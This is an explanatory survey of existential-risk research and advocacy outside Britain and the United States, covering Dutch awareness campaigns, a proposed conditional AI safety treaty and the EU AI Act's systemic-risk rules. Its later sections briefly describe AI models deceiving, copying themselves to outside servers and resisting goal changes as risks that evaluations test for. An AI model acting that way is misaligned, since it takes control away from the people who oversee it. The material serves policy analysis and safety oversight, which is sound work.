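# Existential-risk research and advocacy outside Britain and the United States

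## What existential-risk research is and where it is done

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to make those events less likely. After 1945, some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb warned that their work could end civilisation, and environmental scientists later gave similar warnings about pollution and climate change. Most of them wrote about one danger at a time. In the early 2000s the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped the dangers under one name, and specialised institutes followed in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Smaller groups now study these risks in Stockholm, Amsterdam, Geneva, Kyoto and elsewhere, often with different ideas about which matter most.

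### Existential and global catastrophic risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they reach and whether those people can recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A terminal harm need not be fatal, since Bostrom's examples for a single person include a lifetime in prison. Most scholars would also count a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential risk.

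A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers, so existential risks are its most extreme cases. Researchers have not agreed on how large the loss must be. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), written for the United Nations disaster office, collects the main proposals. Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to a quarter, together with severe damage to critical systems such as food supply. Covid-19 killed between 7 million and 20 million people, so it may meet the 10-million threshold, but it falls far short of a tenth of humanity. Even the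 1918 influenza, on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive.

A nuclear winter could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Suppose smoke from burning cities dims the sun and ruins harvests for years, and two billion people starve, but the survivors keep enough seed, tools and knowledge to rebuild. Losing about 24% of everyone alive would be a global catastrophe by most standards, though just short of Kemp's threshold of a quarter. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover. Bostrom likewise judged in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not permanently destroy humankind's potential. Some climate and crop modellers now think such a war could starve more than two billion people, far worse than most people had in mind then, but on Bostrom's definition the death toll alone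 does not make it existential.

The example is clear-cut only because it assumes recovery, and before a war nobody could know that the survivors would rebuild. Bostrom's standard for all-out nuclear war is that an existential risk exists so long as we cannot be sure humanity would pull through. By that standard, the India–Pakistan case carries some existential risk too, so it is more accurate to call the war a global catastrophe with some chance of becoming an existential one. That chance is hard to estimate. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds relatively greater uncertainty at both ends of the causal chain, in fires and emissions at the start and in ecosystem services and social and economic effects at the end, where human decisions come into play. Rebuilding is among these later effects, so whether the catastrophe would be existential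 depends on a part of the problem that researchers understand poorly.

### The core and what it puts first

The core of the field is the institutes, funders and communities in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area that founded it and still shape it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and has since closed; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2011. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, describes three overlapping waves. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, dominated the first. The second came with the growth after 2009 of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and pays more attention to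 global systems. Beard and Torres add that the waves are not rival camps and that many scholars have moved between them.

Researchers in the core of the field usually rank advanced AI and engineered pandemics first, mostly because of concern for the long-run future. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view, if humanity could last for a very long time, extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so a danger that could kill everyone outranks one that leaves survivors. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known ranking in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 from AI not aligned with human aims and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord acknowledges that these personal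 judgements are very uncertain.

Ord's list takes the dangers one by one, which critics consider too simple. Disaster scientists split risk into hazard (the harmful event), exposure (who or what is in its way) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). Lara Mani and colleagues argued in 2021 that a fairly modest eruption could do worldwide damage if it struck near a cluster of shipping lanes and undersea cables. Most of the danger in such a case comes from what has been built nearby. The two approaches can also lead researchers to compare estimates of different things. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's figure for volcanoes, 1 in 10,000, with an estimate by Mani and Michael Cassidy that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century is as high as 1 in 6. The figures could both be right, because Ord was estimating the chance of a much narrower outcome, that volcanoes permanently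 destroy humanity's potential.

### Who writes the research

The best evidence on the field's geography comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They grouped the documents by shared references, since papers that cite many of the same works probably address related topics. They removed documents that had almost no references in common with the rest, along with very small groups. After reading titles and abstracts, they also voted to remove whole groups that used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as the threat an illness poses to one patient.

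That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations of the field, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. Output grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, but diplomats seem to give it more attention. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who work on catastrophic risk in New Zealand, found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library concern nuclear war.

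Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also have substantial shares, and very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sundaram and Mani found a similar distribution in Scopus, a commercial database, with 64.8% for the United States and Britain, 38.8% for the rest of Europe, 3.6% for southern and south-eastern Asia, 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. (These add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in several regions counts for each.) The second count is not independent confirmation, though, since it relies on the same two English phrases.

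A search for two phrases misses a lot of relevant work, and Jehn and colleagues discuss several of the gaps. Much technical work on AI safety appears on web forums that scholarly catalogues do not index. Other researchers study the same dangers in different words. A group at the University of Helsinki models shocks to the world's food supply that are large enough to qualify, but uses neither phrase, and most of the nuclear-winter literature predates both. The search also misses much of the work on societal collapse and on polycrisis, in which crises in several global systems become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. It even missed a paper by Jehn and others on growing seaweed after a nuclear war, because the paper contains neither phrase.

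The review also does not discuss the gap left by searching for English phrases. A Spanish paper about *riesgos catastróficos globales* would match only if it also contained one of those phrases, and the same is true of work in Japanese, Chinese or Portuguese. Nobody knows how many papers the search misses this way. The 60% figure is therefore a decent estimate of who writes under the field's English labels, but a weaker guide to who studies catastrophes of this size. A handful of authors wrote most of the food-security cluster, so a country's share could also shift visibly if a few prolific researchers changed jobs.

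### Why location can change priorities

Researchers in Nairobi and Berkeley may rank the risks differently, even though extinction would be the same disaster in both places. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction this century and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills half the world's population, after which the survivors recover fully. With a population of eight billion, multiplying each probability by the number of lives at stake gives 80 million expected deaths from extinction and 400 million from the other catastrophe.

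If only people alive today count, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A 10% chance of losing half of them means 400 million, which is five times worse. If future people count too, extinction also prevents all later lives, while the half-loss prevents roughly none, assuming full recovery. If a trillion people would otherwise follow us, the 1% chance of extinction means about 10 billion expected lives lost, 25 times as many as the 10% chance of the half-loss.

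The ranking flips once the number of future people passes 32 billion, far fewer than a trillion, because 1% of 40 billion (the eight billion alive now plus those 32 billion) is also 400 million. At roughly 130 million births a year, humanity gets there in about 250 years. The assumption of full recovery matters more than the trillion figure. If one in ten of these half-losses led to a permanent collapse that cost as many future lives as extinction, the chance of losing the future that way would be 10% of 10%, or 1%, the same as the chance of extinction. The half-loss would then be the worse risk even for a longtermist, since its expected death toll among people alive now is also higher.

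For a government that counts only its five million present citizens, extinction means 50,000 expected deaths. A famine that kills half of humanity means 250,000 if the deaths are spread evenly across the world, but they would not be. A country of that size that depends on imported grain and loses 80% of its people faces 400,000 expected deaths. A food-exporting island that loses 10% faces 50,000, the same as from extinction. The ranking of the two risks therefore depends on the country's exposure and vulnerability, which in turn depend on its location and preparations.

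A country's ability to reduce a risk also matters. If food stores cut the national death rate in the half-loss from 50% to 40%, they save 50,000 expected lives, as many as eliminating the entire 1% risk of extinction would save in that country. A small state can build food stores on its own, but it has far less influence over AI companies in California. Two careful people could therefore accept the same probabilities and still work on different problems. This doesn't settle whom a government ought to count, and a longtermist would say that leaving out future people is a mistake.

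### Groups outside the core

Two directories give a rough picture of the organisations: the World Academy of Art and Science's *Existential Risk Networks*, whose entries run to 2024, and the list in Sundaram and Mani, from May 2025. A listing suggests that a group existed around then, but does not establish that it is still active in December 2026. Sundaram and Mani's list, for example, includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which they describe elsewhere in the same review as closed.

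| Region | Group | Founded | Main risk | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | Existential Risk Observatory, Amsterdam | about 2022 | AI, man-made pandemics | Informing public debate |
| | Global Challenges Foundation, Stockholm | 2012 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction | Reports on catastrophic risks and their governance |
| | Stockholm Resilience Centre | 2007 | Damage to the Earth systems that societies depend on | Environmental research |
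| | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Geneva | 2021 | Global catastrophic risks in general | Linking researchers with UN policymakers |
| Latin America and Spain | Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | by 2023 | Global catastrophic risks in general | Policy reports for Spanish-speaking countries |
| Canada | Cascade Institute, British Columbia | 2020 | Polycrisis | Research on how crises interact |
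| | Centre for International Governance Innovation, Waterloo | 2001 | Advanced AI, including loss of control | Proposals for an international agreement |
| Australia | Council for the Human Future | 2020 | Many catastrophic risks arriving together | Calls for a world plan of action |
| Asia | Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability, Kyoto | 2013 | Disasters, climate, food, water, AI | Training future leaders |
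| Africa | African Centre for Disaster Studies | early 2000s | Disasters | Research and training |
| International | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | 2017 | Sudden collapse of food production | Research on emergency food sources |

ALLFED is hard to assign to one country because its researchers are spread over several. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, much of its work concerns resilient foods, which could make up for a severe global shortfall in ordinary farming.

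Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk, yet their own list of institutes mainly dedicated to the subject includes the Kyoto school and a centre at Peking University. The inconsistency is probably about what counts as a focus. The Kyoto school's programme covers water and food as well as AI, and the school might not describe itself in the core's vocabulary. Neither directory has an entry for New Zealand, although Boyd and Wilson have published several papers on how islands might survive a global catastrophe.

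## Raising public awareness: groups founded in the Netherlands

Two groups founded in the Netherlands try to reduce existential risk by telling the public about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021, publishes opinion pieces, holds debates and proposes policy. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in 2023, organises protests and lobbies politicians for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The groups have close ties, and Barten sits on PauseAI's board.

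Barten largely shares the core's ranking of the risks. In a podcast episode, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he calls Ord's estimates probably realistic, including the one for climate change, which is a hundredth of the one for AI. The Dutch groups differ from the core on method. Many effective altruists avoided the press, because journalists might misunderstand or misquote them, and preferred research and private advice. The Dutch groups doubt that experts will have much influence on governments while most voters have never heard of the problem.

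### Why awareness might reduce risk

The argument has four steps. Few people think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Media coverage can change that. Once enough people are worried, they will want governments to act, which will give politicians who would otherwise ignore the issue a reason to take it up. The resulting laws or treaties will make a catastrophe less likely. Barten also expected awareness to bring more researchers and money into the field, which could help even if no law passed.

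PauseAI's leaders explain the third step with an imagined member of the European Parliament. An expert's briefing mostly convinces her, but she does nothing because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters are asking for it. If those voters had been writing to her for six months, she could act on the same briefing. PauseAI says it encountered a real case in February 2026, when the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

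### Articles, debates and protests

By the Observatory's own count, Dutch national newspapers and magazines printed seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without its help. It added two, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, which beat its target of a 25% increase. By November 2024 Barten could cite four pieces in TIME magazine and around 20 other media items over two years.

It also brings experts and politicians together. At its first big debate, at Pakhuis de Zwijger in Amsterdam, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke by video to a full hall of 320 people, and two Dutch members of parliament joined the panel. The evening cost less than €2,000. The organisers decided against inviting a prominent sceptic, reasoning that sceptics get a hearing in plenty of other places, and several people in the audience said they would have liked more of a debate. A second evening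 at the same venue included Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66. The Observatory timed other events to the international AI summits, such as its *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* around the Paris summit of 2025.

PauseAI grew faster and in more countries. According to its *About Us* page, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it held protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit, and in 2025 activists in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined in. It now has branches in much of Europe and in Nigeria, Kenya, Australia and Canada. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, French publications ran about 30 articles on protests by the French branch, Pause IA, whose director went on to lead the whole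 movement. In its charter, PauseAI Global (2026) describes itself as a citizens' movement that is not against technology and wants a pause only until binding international safety standards exist.

In February 2026 PauseAI met members of the European Parliament in Brussels. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that several of them agreed that loss of control over AI is a real threat, and that about 100 people demonstrated outside. A London protest in the first half of the year drew about 300. A rally there on 21 November drew around 1,000, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), and PauseAI called it its largest yet. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the crowd only in the hundreds. Either way,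 these protests are small for a danger that the organisers think could kill everyone. In Germany, Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (September 2026) is about why worry about AI drives so few people onto the streets.

### Experiments on American and Dutch readers

The Observatory tested whether media coverage of the danger from AI raises awareness by running ten surveys of 50 people each, for a total of 500 American and Dutch adults. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. Participants first listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated, as a percentage, the chance that AI would do so. Then they read a news article or watched a video about the danger and answered the same questions again. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

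On average, 40% of participants became more aware in this sense, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were 4.8 percentage points more effective than articles. The effect was 4.3 points larger among women than among men, and 3 points larger among people with a bachelor's degree than among those with other levels of education. Awareness did not make people more supportive of military involvement in AI, though many of the newly aware wanted governments to regulate AI.

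Some of the effect probably comes from the test itself. The study had no control group, and people who have just read about AI and extinction can guess what the researchers hope to hear. The list measure also counts only upward moves. Someone who answers carelessly and happens to name AI the second time counts as a success, while someone who drops AI from the list counts as "no effect" rather than a loss. The average percentage doesn't have that flaw, and it still rose by half.

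The team did not check whether the effect lasted. The Observatory assumes that about half of it lasts, based on earlier research on persuasion. Barten used the same assumption in 2024, when he told potential donors that 34% to 50% of readers newly connected AI with extinction after reading one of the Observatory's articles. With 50 readers per article, the gap between these figures could easily be due to chance.

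### How many people think of AI

To track awareness over time, the Observatory asks people to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Each wave surveys about 300 adults living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, so the series does not cover the Dutch public.

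The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest wave, after the summer of 2026. With samples of this size, chance alone can move a result by about four or five points in either direction. The step from 12% to 15% may therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 7% to 34% is much too large to be explained that way.

The level is less certain than the trend. After the December 2025 wave, Otto Barten called the method rough and said the 24% was not very meaningful by itself, since some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. People who sign up for online studies may also hear more about AI than other Americans do. This wouldn't affect the trend if the mix of participants stayed the same, but if heavy AI users have joined the site since 2022, they could account for part of the rise.

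Larger polls provide a rough check on the Observatory's results. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, cites YouGov polling in which Americans chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In 2023, about 17% chose AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The Observatory found 12% that April without offering a list. The two results fit together quite well, since a list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. YouGov also surveys people who volunteer for its panel, although it weights their answers to match the population. A probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, would measure the level better, but neither series uses one.

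Naming AI also doesn't show that a respondent is worried about it, since respondents have to list three events even if they think extinction is practically impossible. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

The Observatory's own articles cannot explain much of the rise. An extra 27% of American adults is roughly 70 million people. If one reader in five makes the connection and keeps it, which is about what the Observatory's figures imply, its couple of dozen articles would have to be read some 350 million times. The Observatory doesn't claim this, and thinks that faster AI progress and a summer of widely reported incidents with rogue AI systems may have caused the latest jump. News coverage does seem to raise awareness, but mostly when there are events to report.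 PauseAI's leaders would say that this is why a movement has to exist beforehand. They expect some shock to open a brief window for political change, which only people who have already organised will be able to use.

### From awareness to political demand

The evidence for the third step is weaker. In the Observatory's surveys, people who name AI often support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so do some people who don't name it. Fear of extinction may therefore not be the cause of this support. People who already distrust AI companies might be more likely both to name AI and to want a pause.

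*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, is more discouraging for the Dutch groups. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and being unable to connect extinction with their own lives. Advocates could campaign on jobs instead, but a law written to protect jobs might do nothing about loss of control. It could, for example, pay for retraining without restricting the most dangerous training runs. Barten conceded in December 2025 that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

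Barten blamed low awareness for the failure of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The case doesn't fit the theory very well, because legislators were evidently willing to act without a worried majority behind them. They passed the bill in 2024, when the Observatory put awareness at 15%, and the governor vetoed it. More public pressure might have changed the governor's mind, but so might less industry pressure. The Dutch parliament had also passed a motion asking for more AI safety research before the Observatory held its first debate with politicians.

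### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

If voters do demand action, the Observatory wants governments to sign a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten proposed in TIME in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would let AI development continue until models came too close to escaping human control, and would then halt any training within their borders that might be unsafe. PauseAI wants the pause to come first and to end once developers can show that their systems are safe. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in 2025, is closer to Barten's approach because it asks governments to agree on limits in advance.

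In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose that the treaty apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They don't specify the amount, and the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. National AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set the threshold. They would also revise it regularly, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

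Public evaluators with access to the inner workings of each model above the threshold would test it at intervals during development. If they decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, the government concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Barten does not trust developers to make this decision, since they own shares in their companies and focus almost entirely on making models more capable. Accredited private auditors would check each company's security and safety procedures.

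To catch cheating, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. Customs and financial records can reveal where AI chips go, and satellites and electricity data can reveal large data centres. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, perhaps on behalf of an international body so that rival states would not have to trust each other's inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and tracking devices inside the chips the least feasible.

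It is much less clear how an institute would know when to call a halt. In the TIME article Barten suggested allowing general AI models whose risk of loss of control is below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure he took from nuclear reactors. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is that low, evaluators would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Reactor engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts they understand, but no one understands large AI models in that way. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that present tests cannot certify a model as safe. The risks also add up, so ten models that each just met the limit would together carry a risk of about 2% over a century.

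The treaty's effect therefore depends largely on what the institutes do when the evidence is unclear. Requiring developers to prove safety could stop all frontier training at once, much as PauseAI wants, while requiring the institutes to prove danger could let development continue until it was too late. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards requiring proof of safety, since they want the institutes to be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. That would make the treaty less of a compromise than it looked in TIME.

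The other big obstacle is getting the United States and China to sign. China had no official national safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but five Chinese bodies together did similar work. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes replied in Brussels that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that Europe has leverage because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The leverage is real, but the comparison with Paris is weak because the United States helped negotiate that agreement before leaving it. Also, every country that cuts emissions helps a little, whereas a single developer outside an AI treaty could build the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

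Barten admitted in the 2025 podcast that relations between the two countries were bad for cooperation. He expected opinion to shift as AI became visibly more dangerous, and pointed to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons as a relative success. Nine countries have such weapons, far fewer than could have built them. A similar record might not be good enough for AI, since a single failure could end humanity.

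### The risk of a backlash

Publicity could also do harm. Barten, formerly active in the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion, thinks its actions may be one reason many Dutch people moved towards the populist right. He blames those people for the shift, not the activists, and would advise against a protest only if a backlash were nearly certain. But a backlash would set back AI policy regardless of who was to blame.

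AI protests have begun to attract some hostility of this kind. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative American website, Eastman (2026) mocked the September protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. One article doesn't show that the public has split along party lines, and in 2024 Barten could still name Elon Musk and the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson among those who took the danger seriously. The protesters' choice of allies may matter more. In December 2026 Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, which had worked with PauseAI on a London march that February, led hundreds of people to Downing Street to protest against both AI and the energy use of data centres. PauseAI's leaders accept that a mass movement could polarise or turn against AI in general, and say they have designed theirs to avoid this.

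When Barten founded the Observatory, he answered the core's worries about the press by looking at how people had reacted on social media to earlier articles about existential risk. He found no significant panic, depression or politicisation. He also thought that more than 90% of the few dozen articles he had seen were accurate enough, and that opinion pieces let experts choose their own words. This was his own reading of a small number of articles, from before AI became a major political issue. When people object to frightening the public at all, Barten replies that people have a right to know, and that he has never met anyone who wished they had not been told about climate change in the 1990s. That argument would hold even if awareness did nothing to reduce the risk.

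The contrast with Britain and the United States has faded since then. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered at Downing Street in September 2026 after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two researchers in Berkeley have written a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Existential Risk Observatory, meanwhile, has moved towards research. At its May 2026 event, *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, it presented its work with two American partners on the different ways AI could cause extinction.

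Public talks can still give a misleading picture of public opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the Berkeley book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. That outcome is broader than extinction alone, but the estimate is still far above the 15% that the median American gave Rethink Priorities.

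## Systemic risk in European Union law

The European Union adopted binding rules on AI models that might escape human control in 2024, without a mass movement to demand them. They are part of the AI Act, a long law that mostly treats AI as a product that companies have to make safe before they sell it. The Act doesn't use the term existential risk. It uses "systemic risk", which in this law means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. (Scientists use the same words more broadly, for failures that spread through connected systems.)

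### How AI catastrophe got into the Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, and a spam filter almost none. This left a gap for models with many uses. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for self-regulation through codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral in Paris. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on light duties for developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones for developers of models with systemic risk.

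The definition of systemic risk used in *Article 55* of the Act has three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on the model.

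The Act raises loss of control in a recital, an explanatory note that guides how courts read an EU law but creates no duties of its own. *Recital 110* covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation, as well as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a concern it attributes to "international approaches". The phrase about control appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety five weeks before the deal on the Act. At least some of the EU's language about AI catastrophe therefore came through Britain, where the government was already paying attention to the core's worries.

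### Which models count

The Act uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a quick way for regulators to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Under *Article 51*, they presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is at the top of the range of treaty thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

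A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

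Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. A smaller version, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Meta would have had to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

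Computation is a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, as it would in Barten's treaty. The European Commission can therefore raise or lower the threshold, and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission lists a model's number of users, test results and access to tools as possible grounds for doing so. A company whose model is above the threshold can also try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

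Article 55 of the AI Act places four extra duties on the provider of a model classified as having systemic risk. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market. It must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model and its hardware against hackers.

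### What the Code of Practice requires

These rules don't specify how much testing is enough. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill in the details, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

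Under the Code, providers must always assess four risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code links it to a model's deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed, which researchers in the core had discussed for years. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

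Each signatory writes a framework for managing these risks. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, lists the protections it will add at each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing the framework. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or near miss gives it reason to doubt that the framework works.

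Suppose a company sets a tier for models that can copy themselves to an outside server without help. Before release, it writes scenarios of how this might happen and what harm might follow. It tests whether the model can copy itself and whether it tends to try, then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. If the risk is unacceptable under its own framework, the company adds protections and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. It cannot release the model before then. It also runs lighter tests during development, at trigger points it chose in advance.

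The company describes all this in a report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too, with exceptions, for example if it can't find qualified ones. After release it keeps monitoring the model for problems. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

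Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its decision. The Code sets no numerical limit like the 0.002% a year that Barten suggested for a treaty. It does cite the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which gives the AI Office grounds to object if a company treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

### The groups around Brussels

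Several small organisations outside the core tried to shape these rules. The Future Society started at Harvard and does much of its work in Brussels. Two think tanks also have offices there: Pour Demain, which is Swiss, and the Centre for Future Generations, which is based in Brussels and works on emerging technologies. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, opened in Paris in 2024. ORCG, the Spanish-speaking group formerly called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, took an interest because Spain was preparing to test the Act's rules with companies.

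The Future Society made the request that most resembles the final law. In September 2023 it published a blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, for sorting general-purpose models into tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable. Three months later, negotiators agreed on an Act with two tiers. But the Act might well have had tiers without the blueprint. Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models before it appeared, and the Spanish government, which chaired the talks among member states that autumn, circulated its own tiered proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a much richer American non-profit, had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose models.

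ORCG's recommendations, published in Spanish in 2023, are even harder to connect to anything in the text. The Centre for Future Generations put much of its effort into a different idea, a publicly funded European laboratory for trustworthy AI modelled on the physics centre CERN. Neither the Act nor the Code provides for such a laboratory.

The Code offered a better opportunity, since more than a thousand companies, academics and campaigners could comment on the drafts. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA all took part. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The drafts show what changed, but not whose comments led to the changes. None of the nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter came from these groups. Five of them worked at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford or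 the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, so the British and American core was more directly involved in writing the Code than the Brussels groups were.

Since then the groups have mostly argued about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. Because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, they also want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Finally, they ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. The letter is good evidence that the groups have not secured everything they want, above all independent checks.

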